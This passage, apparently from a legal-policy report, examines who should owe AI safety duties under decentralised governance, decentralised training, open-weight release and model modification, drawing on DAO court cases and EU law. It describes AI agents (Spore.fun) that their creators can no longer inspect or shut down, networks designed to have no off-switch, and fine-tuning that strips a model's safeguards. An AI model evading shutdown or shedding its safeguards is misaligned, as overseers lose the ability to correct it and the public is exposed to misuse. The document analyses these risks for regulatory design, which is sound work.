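*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) concerned software that let people place leveraged bets on the prices of virtual currencies. A company called bZeroX had operated it and held "administrator keys" that let the company update the code, suspend trading and direct the funds. In August 2021 the company transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, said the founders believed this would put the software beyond regulators' reach.

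The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 and settled with the company and its two founders on the same day. It treated token holders who had voted as members of the DAO. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this would discourage voting. Her objection resembles the worry that a duty based on control will encourage people to give up control.

A federal court in San Francisco first let the CFTC serve the lawsuit through the help chat box on Ooki DAO's website and a notice in its online forum. The CFTC had said that it could find no publicly identifiable people associated with the DAO, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Ordered to Serve Former Founders Ooki DAO Case*. But it knew who the founders were and that they held tokens. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) reports that once this emerged, Judge William Orrick ordered the CFTC to serve the founders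 as well. He also called suing the organisation instead of its token holders a permissible litigation strategy, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum Chat Box* (2022).

Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so Orrick entered a default judgment against it in June 2023. He fined it $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered its website taken down. The order also covered outside companies that hosted the site or registered its name (McGinley, 2023, *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*). Those companies had addresses and could take the site down even if no token holder cooperated.

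Two parts of Orrick's reasoning matter for AI. The federal statute defines a "person" to include associations, so he could hold the DAO liable without giving it a new legal form. California's SB 53 does not define "person", so the state's officials would have a harder argument. Orrick also found that the token holders controlled the software because they controlled the keys. Industry groups that joined the case to oppose the CFTC had argued that voting on governance was different from operating a trading platform.

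Because nobody defended the DAO, the judge had to assume that the CFTC's well-pleaded facts were true, which makes the judgment weaker authority than one from a contested case. Even so, the case shows that a regulator can name, notify and fine a group with no office, though not that it can collect the money.

### Which token holders are partners

Private plaintiffs have tried to use partnership law to hold the people behind a DAO liable. In California, co-owners of a for-profit business can be partners without intending to be, and each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts unless they have arranged otherwise.

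*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) involved the same software as the CFTC's case. In November 2021 a developer fell for a phishing attack, and a hacker used the stolen keys to take about $55 million. Nineteen users, who had lost about $1.7 million, sued the founders and several companies for negligence. A federal court in San Diego allowed much of the case to proceed and held that all the token holders could be partners. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) explains the ruling and notes that not everyone accepts that view. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* points out that the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it had to assume the users' allegations were true. The judge particularly criticised a founder's comments about using the DAO to avoid regulators.

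In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the court looked more closely at what makes someone a partner. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency, puts it up as collateral to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps part of the reward. Andrew Samuels, who lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities.

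Dolphin, a company that said it had no tie to Lido, argued that Lido was only software running without human management. Judge Vince Chhabria pointed out that, according to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and employed more than 70 people. Anyone might be able to copy the code, but Samuels was suing the people who ran one copy of it as a business.

The investors argued that a partner must have ultimate control over a business, and that none of them had it. Chhabria replied that the partnership as a whole must control the business, while each partner needs only a right to take part in managing it. Samuels also did not have to show an agreement to share profits, because California law treats profit-sharing as evidence of a partnership but does not require it.

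Chhabria then considered the allegations against each investor. Paradigm had guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly was a closer call, but it had voted for Lido to sell it more tokens and said it looked forward to being more active. He kept all three in the case but dismissed Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed only that it had bought tokens and that one of its founders had praised Lido.

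| Case | What the court called the DAO | Who could be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| *Ooki* | An unincorporated association | The association, which token holders controlled by voting |
| *Sarcuni* | A partnership, on the facts alleged | Any token holder |
| *Samuels* | A partnership, on the facts alleged | Holders who could take a meaningful part in running it |

Partnership is a legal form, but the law imposes it on people because of how they behave. To find the partners in Lido, Chhabria had to ask much the same questions as an official trying to establish who had control. But partnership assigns liability more crudely. A partner who opposed the release of a dangerous model could still have to pay for all the harm it did, whereas under a rule based on control over each decision, responsibility would fall first on those who chose to release it.

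The reasoning in *Samuels* also gives investors a reason to stay passive. Robot Ventures escaped liability for now because nobody alleged that it had said or done much. An investor in an AI network might therefore buy many tokens and never vote, even if its vote could have stopped a dangerous training run. A limited duty for veto holders who had been warned, like the duty for Tern's board, would weaken that incentive.

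### Volunteers who make no profit

The forty volunteers do not run a business for profit, so they are probably an association and not a partnership. California no longer applies the traditional rule that any member of such a group might have to pay for the whole group's wrongs. Under the state's Corporations Code, members of a nonprofit association are not liable for its debts merely because they are members, but they remain responsible for harm they cause themselves.

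Suppose the volunteers then issue tokens and promise the holders a share of what the water-plant model earns. They might now be partners. The model would be the same, and the volunteer who corrected the spelling and received a few tokens in thanks would have the same influence over it as before. Yet that volunteer could be liable for everything the group owes under the reasoning in *Sarcuni*, though probably not under the reasoning in *Samuels*.

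In 2024, Wyoming created by statute a legal form for groups of this kind, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. At least 100 people can form one by agreement, which can be inferred from their conduct, and they can govern it through software. The association is a legal person that can own property and go to court in its own name. It can earn money if it spends the money on its nonprofit purpose, and it can pay members reasonably for their work. Members are not liable for its actions merely because they are members.

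Forty people are too few for the 2024 statute, but an older Wyoming law on nonprofit associations requires only two. Either law would give an official a body to name in a lawsuit, but neither would ensure that the body had any money or could control the model. A safety law that relied on this form alone could protect the volunteers who chose to release the model and leave the state with a claim against a body that has no money. Those volunteers should therefore owe duties of their own.

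### Training with and without a coordinator

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, a central body coordinates computers in several places, whereas decentralised training has no coordinator.

In one method of decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of a model on different data, and the copies exchange updates to stay alike. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections if the copies exchanged updates after every step. Newer methods allow up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts the traffic by about the same factor.

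The cost is a somewhat worse model. In one set of experiments, going from one site to eight was equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this to 10,000 sites. Since 10,000 is about 8 multiplied by itself 4.43 times, matching the performance of a single site would take

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

times as much compute. Nobody has tested this at such a scale, so the figure is only a guide.

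Distributed training hardly changes who should owe a safety duty. If a company trains a model in five data centres, it makes the same decisions as it would in one. The company isn't much harder to find, either. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies, and Kryś and colleagues expect newer methods to make this easier. Officials would then have trouble detecting the run, but once they found it, they would still have a developer to hold responsible.

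Decentralised training might have no such developer. But Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol (the shared rules and software that participating computers follow) had become fully decentralised, although several start-ups were aiming for this.

### Who ran INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-2 is a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, released in May 2025. Its developers started with an existing model, QwQ-32B, and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the approaches that led to better answers more likely. Volunteers' computers generated the attempts, and separate training nodes used them to adjust the weights. The volunteers' computers used about four times as much compute as the training nodes.

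*INTELLECT-2* (2025) lists 18 contributors of computing power in its acknowledgements, most by online handles such as "oldmankotaro", so an official would struggle to serve legal papers on them. But the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training run, and it is the obvious party to ask about the choice of model, the training and the release.

Outside tests cast some doubt on the result. Kryś and colleagues cite benchmarks on which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. The cause could be the decentralised method or a more general problem with how researchers do this kind of reinforcement learning.

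Covenant-72B was more ambitious because its developers trained all 72 billion parameters from scratch over ordinary internet links. Anyone could join or leave during the run without permission, and a mechanism called Gauntlet checked contributions and rewarded contributors. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the model as broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. That is the developers' own assessment, and models of this size are far from the frontier.

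Epoch AI attributes the run to Covenant AI, an organisation that also operates the network used for the run. People could supply computers without anyone's approval, but they had no say in the model's design, the data or what Gauntlet would reward, because somebody had already made those choices. So by the strict definition of Kryś and colleagues, INTELLECT-2 was not decentralised, and Covenant-72B probably wasn't either.

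A statute that covers whoever "trained" a model could, if read broadly, include a person who lent one graphics card for a weekend. Legislators should say that supplying computers does not by itself make someone a developer. SB 53 also covers whoever "initiated" the training, a term that describes Prime Intellect and Covenant AI much better.

### How far such runs are behind

Epoch AI estimates that, in December 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last long enough, and does not expect these models to reach the frontier this decade.

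It questions how many computers people will contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network of that size running for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The first run would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but not California's threshold, and the second would far exceed both.

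The EU threshold may be closer than Epoch AI's comparison with the frontier suggests. Covenant AI's network was running at about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed it would need

10²⁵ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁷) = 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds,

or a little over four months, to reach the EU's threshold, and about three and a half years to reach California's. If the network became 20 times faster, it could reach California's threshold in about nine weeks.

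### The "No-Off Problem"

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) considers a network whose participants supply computers and receive part-ownership of the model in return. Each computer holds only a piece of the model, and the design prevents anyone from assembling the whole. The model can keep running as long as enough computers stay online to hold all the pieces.

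It would stop only if nearly everyone left at about the same time and no new participants joined. Long expects the money to make this harder. Owners would earn income by keeping a valuable model running, and those who left would give up that income while others continued to earn it.

Long suggests an emergency measure for networks that check only a sample of contributions and take a deposit from anyone caught sending false ones. An outsider willing to lose enough deposits could keep sending bad updates and ruin the training run. This would not work if the network could easily check every contribution, and he says the only option might then be to disrupt the communication infrastructure.

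Long nevertheless thinks that decentralisation would reduce the overall risk. He argues that everybody would know what data the model was trained on, no single company would control it, and nobody could take a copy and strip out its safeguards. He works at Pluralis Research, which builds such networks. When he wrote, nobody had shown that a large model could be made impossible to extract. Even with these benefits, thousands of owners might all be able to see that a model could shut down water plants, yet each might expect someone else to test it.

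### Nobody to address, or nobody who can act

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) go further. They argue that AI laws rely on the assumption that someone can receive an order and change what the system does, and that decentralisation can defeat this assumption in two ways. Officials may be unable to find anyone to address (an "accountability gap"), or they may find someone who cannot change the system (an "incapacitation gap").

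Their main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of its developers, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts continued to process transactions. An American appeals court recognised the same problem that year in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, holding that the Treasury could not use its sanctions powers against the unchangeable contracts because nobody could own them.

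Hu and Rong also give the example of Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents. The agents run on hardware that hides their activity even from the people who own it. According to Hu and Rong, the people who launched the first agents can no longer inspect the agents or shut them down.

Giving a system a legal form would close only one of the gaps. Hu and Rong discuss a proposal for an "Algorithmic Corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would operate. Officials could sue it, but its owners still might not be able to stop the AI systems. Similarly, an association under Wyoming's statute could have a duty to withdraw a model but no power to do so.

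Hu and Rong therefore want to move the rules into the protocol, so that a forbidden action fails instead of leading to a penalty. ERC-8183, a draft standard for Ethereum, shows how this could work. When one agent hires another, the standard holds the payment until an evaluator confirms the work. A training network could similarly withhold rewards until a tester confirmed that the latest version of the model could not attack water plants.

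### Whether protocol authors are in control

Somebody would have to write that rule, choose the tester and decide what counts as passing. One reply to Hu and Rong is that these people control safety decisions, so the law can give them duties in the ordinary way. Hu and Rong largely accept this. They say that officials can still address the "substrate-builders", such as hardware makers and the maintainers of core software, who may hold great power with little democratic accountability. Their argument is therefore more about who should bear a duty than about whether anyone can.

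The history of Tornado Cash supports the reply. Its core contracts could be changed until May 2020, when its developers organised a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed anyone's power to alter them. Giving up that power was a decision, and identifiable people arranged it. The Dutch court likewise found that the software worked as its makers had designed it to, and so refused to treat it as something that had simply happened.

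A law could therefore require the people who launch an AI training run to assess beforehand what the model might learn to do, and to keep a way to stop the run until someone has tested the result. It could also treat giving up the power to stop a run as a safety decision that requires its own assessment. This would also apply to Spore.fun's creators, because they chose to build agents they could not shut down.

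Maintainers who can still update a protocol have continuing control, but often less than it appears. If an update would stop a run, participants may refuse to install it and keep using the old version. The maintainers' duty should then be to publish the update and warn the participants, not to guarantee that the run stops. Industry groups would also reasonably object that someone who writes a general training library does not decide what strangers train with it.

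| Who | What they can decide | A duty that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a general training library | What the code can do | None for a particular run |
| People who design and launch a run | The data, the rules for joining and whether anyone can stop it | Assess the risks and keep a way to stop the run |
| Maintainers who can update the protocol | Later changes to the rules | Act on serious warnings and publish a fix |
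| People who check contributions | Which updates enter the model | Stop accepting updates when an official lawfully orders a halt |
| Contributors of computers | Whether their own machines take part | Disconnect after a specific official warning |

When several of these people make a decision together, the EU's approach to joint control could divide the responsibility among them. The contributors should have the smallest duty. Someone with one graphics card cannot assess a model when the card may hold only part of it, but they can switch the card off.

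Rules in the protocol would still be useful because they take effect immediately and do not depend on finding everyone. But they apply only to people who use that protocol. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents could move to a more permissive one. Similarly, volunteers who disliked a testing rule could copy the training software and delete the rule. They would then have designed and launched their own run, and would take on the duties that come with doing so.

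The reply fails if the authors are anonymous and have given up their keys, and strangers keep the training run going. Duties for everyone else might still limit the damage. Studies cited by Hu and Rong found that sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through Tornado Cash. The contracts kept running, but less money reached them because the companies that connected people to Tornado Cash complied. An AI network might likewise lose most of its users if websites stopped linking to it and exchanges stopped trading its token. But this might not prevent an attack on a water plant, because the attacker might need the model only once.

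## Applying the test to open-source and open-weight projects

Developers rarely start a training run that nobody can stop, but they routinely give up control of finished models by publishing the weights. Suppose Tern's board lets the volunteers' vote stand, and Tern uploads the water-plant model to a public repository. A small firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on pump manuals. A software company builds the result into an assistant for utilities, and an engineer at a waterworks asks it why a valve keeps sticking. Someone else downloads the same weights to use in an attack on the waterworks.

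While Tern kept the weights, it could have refused to serve any of these people. After publication it shares control with all of them.

| Who | What they can still do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Tern | Publish warnings and corrected versions | Change or recall other people's copies |
| Repository that stores the files | Check files, restrict downloads, take the model down | Delete copies that people already have |
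| Firm that fine-tunes the model | Test its own changes and decide whether to publish them | See everything that happened in the original training |
| Cloud company that runs the model for customers | Monitor use, refuse requests, close accounts | Stop people from running the model elsewhere |
| Company that builds a product | Limit the model's data and tools, require human approval | Prevent misuse outside its product |
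| User | Decide what to ask and what to do with the answer | Find most hidden flaws |

The software company could prevent the assistant from opening the wrong valve by requiring the engineer's approval first. No such precaution by the company would stop the attacker, who runs a private copy of the model without the assistant. Apart from the waterworks' own defences, the last chance to prevent the attack came when Tern was deciding whether to publish.

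The documents that come with a model do little to settle who is responsible. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, can pass on information but cannot allocate responsibility. Permissive licences such as Apache and MIT leave little room to restrict what people do with a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that adapters, hosting services and deployers set up their own safety governance, but treats responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

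### Buytaert's case for dividing responsibility

In July 2026, Dries Buytaert argued that responsibility follows control, after reports that US officials had considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He strongly supports open weights. On dri.es, he objected that much of the debate treated a model's release as the only decision that counts.

He compares open-weight models to Drupal, whose code anyone can copy and change. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, not the Drupal project. But the project controls how it handles security flaws. When someone reports a flaw privately, its security team keeps the report confidential until a fix is ready, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade.

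After releasing its model, Tern could similarly study new ways around the safeguards, warn the companies that build on the model and offer them a corrected version. The comparison works less well for attackers. Site owners install Drupal's fixes because the flaws endanger their own sites, whereas someone who wants to shut down a water plant will keep the old model.

Buytaert once wanted software to have a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. He now prefers the way governments regulate driving. They set standards for car makers and license drivers, and many American states hold bars liable for serving visibly drunk customers who later hurt someone. For AI, he would likewise give developers, repositories and product builders duties over what each controls, and hold users responsible for deliberate misuse.

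He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions was yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just move access to another country or distribution channel?

He uses "catastrophic" to mean mass casualties or comparably systemic harm. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that threshold, though he thought one eventually would. Tern's model might not reach it if it worked against one badly defended plant, but probably would if it worked against thousands.

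The second question could excuse every developer. If three companies are about to publish similar models, each can truthfully say that blocking its own release would change little. The same problem arises with a six-to-three vote among Tern's volunteers, where no single vote made the difference, and officials could handle it the same way, by considering the releases together. They cannot do that when one of the developers is in a country that won't cooperate, and in that case Buytaert's question is a serious one.

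A government is unlikely to have clear evidence that an unpublished model is dangerous unless its developer has tested it, so his test for blocking also needs a rule requiring developers to test their models.

### The last decision anyone controls

The opposing view also starts from control but gives most of the duty to the first developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains why. Nobody can recall released weights or monitor their use centrally. People can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning and data, and they have already done so to thousands of open-weight text models. If nobody can reliably prevent misuse after release, the developer must do most of the work of preventing it beforehand.

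Buytaert concedes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often that happens, and how sure a government should be before it intervenes.

In a statement published by Anthropic and covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he said open-weight models might carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. He wanted mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently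 capable models, open or closed.

Amodei was partly answering an industry letter. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter, dated 24 July, and that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter warned that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Amodei rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He said testing should settle such questions.

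Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open one. Still, Amodei and Buytaert agree on the developer's main duty, which is to test a capable model before publishing it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights misses the real weakness. It cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on as few as ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. The experiment shows that a closed model can be just as easy to corrupt. But a company that keeps the weights can inspect what customers train on, close an account or switch off the service. Tern could do none of these once it had published its model.

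Developers can also give up control gradually. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Tern could first give the weights to a few waterworks and security researchers, then publish them only if the tests went well. A recipient might leak the weights, but Tern would have a chance to learn from the tests before taking an irreversible step.

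### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act exempts some open-source developers from paperwork, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to The Stack, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and perhaps 126 more.

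A provider that qualifies for the exemption does not have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission would reject a licence that forbids commercial use, or one that makes companies with very many users ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done. The provider may charge for optional support but not for access, and advertisements on the only site that hosts the model count as a charge. The licence may forbid especially dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate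 and doesn't single out particular groups.

The exemption disappears if the model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. If Tern had used 3 × 10²⁵, it would owe the full duties no matter how permissive its licence was. Those duties include assessing and mitigating risks throughout the model's life, and the Commission interprets this to include use after release. Tern could keep studying the model and warning people about it, but it could do little to mitigate risks from copies on computers it doesn't control. Storing the files would not make the repository a provider.

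The forty volunteers' model took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would count as general-purpose but fall below the threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk, the volunteers would have to provide a summary of the training data but not report on whether the model could attack a water plant. They might not even have to provide the summary, because the act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and a hobby project that gives its model away may not count as one.

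EU legislators justified the exemption partly by saying that open models are already transparent. This is true of their design, but the weights don't show what harm a model could do to a waterworks. Somebody has to run tests to find that out.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. The European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Tern's model, the threshold is

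3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 1 × 10²⁵ operations.

At the chip prices used for California's threshold, that much work would cost about $14 million.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, it applies a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. This produces an odd result in the middle of the range.

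| Change to Tern's model | Compute used | Provider if it knows Tern's figure? | Provider if it cannot know or estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on pump manuals | 3 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Longer retraining | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| Very extensive retraining | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

Tern could therefore keep the firm in the middle row from becoming a provider just by publishing one number. Five unconnected groups could modify the model in turn, each using 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Together they would use half as much compute as the original training, but none would cross the one-third threshold alone.

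Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model generally has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks of the new version because, according to the Commission, the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the danger.

The guidelines mention control only in a footnote. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, officials may have to decide whether the customer or the developer modified it. The European Commission says that who controls the weights may be an important factor. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

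### Cheap changes to a model

The amount of compute someone uses is a poor measure of control. Anyone who downloads Tern's weights fully controls that copy, whether they spend $14 million on it or nothing.

A change that uses little compute can also matter more than one that uses a lot. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which people removed safeguards at relatively low cost while keeping most of a model's abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. The paper cites a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques that improve a finished model. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For Tern's model, 1 per cent is 3 × 10²³ operations,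 about 3 per cent of the Commission's threshold. A firm could therefore make the model much more capable without becoming a provider, although better benchmark scores don't always mean greater danger.

The Commission could defend its threshold on practical grounds. Williams and colleagues report that the Hugging Face repository alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A threshold low enough to cover every removal of safeguards would also cover most of these.

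A law could instead apply a test based on the model's behaviour. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal to treat a modified model as a new one if its behaviour has changed enough, measured directly or by proxy. This test would detect missing safeguards, but a hobbyist might have to run measurements to find out whether the law applied. The test would therefore do badly on California's criterion that people should know in advance whether they have duties.

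The Commission's reasoning suggests a better division of responsibility. If the original developer is excused from assessing large modifications because it cannot foresee them, it should be responsible for the small ones it can foresee. Almost any developer can foresee that somebody will remove a model's safeguards. Tern should therefore test the water-plant model without its safeguards before publishing it, and give those safeguards no weight when deciding whether to release it.

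Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model has made a safety decision too. A law could forbid anyone from knowingly publishing a version that lacks the original's safeguards against catastrophic misuse, however little compute the change took. The rule would give repositories a clear reason to remove such versions, though attackers would ignore it.

### Stewards of open-source software

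The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software, takes another approach to open-source projects. It places its heaviest duties on manufacturers, the companies that put products on the market under their own names, and lighter duties on "open-source software stewards". A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. The nonprofit association behind Drupal would probably qualify.

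A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent it is involved in developing the product. The authorities cannot fine a steward. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the act. Most of the act's duties are due to apply from December 2027.

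This regime combines control with legal form. An organisation becomes a steward because of what it does for a project, even if it owns none of the code, but only if it is a legal person. Neither EleutherAI, while it was just a chat server, nor the forty volunteers could have been stewards. A group could avoid the role by never incorporating, but it would have little reason to, because the duties are light and breaching them carries no fines.

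When a project has no steward, the act still covers manufacturers that build the project's code into their products, and they must check the parts they use. That works for ordinary software, where most of the harm reaches people through a product. But checks by manufacturers would not stop someone who attacks a waterworks using weights downloaded from a repository. The act also defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as software.

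### Proposals for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues set out three ways to deal with people who modify models. A government could regulate them directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on guidance and ordinary liability law.

They would regulate a modifier directly only if two conditions are met. First, the modifications must have raised an existing risk to an unacceptable level or created a new one, or be sufficiently likely to have done so. Second, regulating the modifier as well as the original developer must meaningfully reduce that risk. The firm that fine-tuned Tern's model on pump manuals might meet the first condition if the model learned from them how to damage pumps. It would meet the second if it could test for this and remove the worst material.

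Modifiers that met both conditions might have to test for new dangerous abilities or report accidents. A law could identify them by a specific criterion, such as a compute threshold, or a general one, such as having reason to believe that a change makes the risk unacceptable. General criteria fit the law's purpose better and need fewer updates, but they leave people less certain whether the law applies to them.

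Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and covering modification risks in any rules for original developers. They would impose direct duties on modifiers only if modifiers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. They found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

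Their suggested duty to prevent dangerous modifications fits closed models much better than open ones. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit what customers change, but Tern cannot do so after publishing the weights. For Tern, the duty would in practice be to test thoroughly or not to publish.

### How two firms respond to a safety rule

Putting a duty on one firm can also change what another firm does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a game between a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one market. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for one firm or both. The firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer then decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. If either firm withdraws,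 both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. If the developer contributes *d*, the specialist contributes *s* and they split the revenue equally, then

developer's profit = ½(*d* + *s*) − *d*²

specialist's profit = ½(*d* + *s*) − *s*²

Without regulation, each firm does best by contributing 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone and the developer contributes nothing, the specialist will reach 0.49 by itself because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves its cost of 0.0625.

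| Floor | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, a safety floor that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. The loss is largest at the bottom of that range, where final safety falls by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one slightly above 0.5 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, for any fixed split that gives both firms a share, some weak floor makes the product less safe.

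The firms would not reach the result in the last row by themselves. The specialist moves last and would gain by contributing less than it had promised, so its promise is not credible without the floor.

Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law, or show whether governments should use audits, taxes or liability. The game also fits open-weight models less well than closed ones. A developer that gives its weights away often receives no share of the specialist's revenue. In these equations, a developer with no share contributes no safety with or without a rule, so a safety floor for the specialist cannot reduce the developer's contribution. Real developers also care about their reputations and other laws, which the equations leave out.

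The specialist in the game can add safety but never remove it, so the game leaves out the main worry about open weights, which is that someone will strip out the safeguards. The game still gives a good reason not to move Tern's duties onto the companies that build products with its models, especially if those companies pay Tern.

### Whether duties would drive volunteers away

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), argued that creators of general-purpose models, like makers of web browsers or calculators, cannot guarantee that their products will be used harmlessly. If the law makes them liable for harmful use, he said, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to build such models. He wanted governments to instead regulate risky applications in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure.

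The objection is strong against holding a creator liable for everything strangers do with a model. It is weaker against a duty to test, which only requires the creator to find out what the model can do and respond sensibly. Rules for waterworks also can't do much about an attacker who won't follow them.

The thresholds already in use would exempt most volunteers. At the same chip prices, the compute needed to reach even the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model costs about $139,000, and the thresholds for systemic risk and for the California and New York laws are at least 100 times higher. Someone who fine-tunes a model over a weekend is far below all of these. Amodei also supports exempting less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities.

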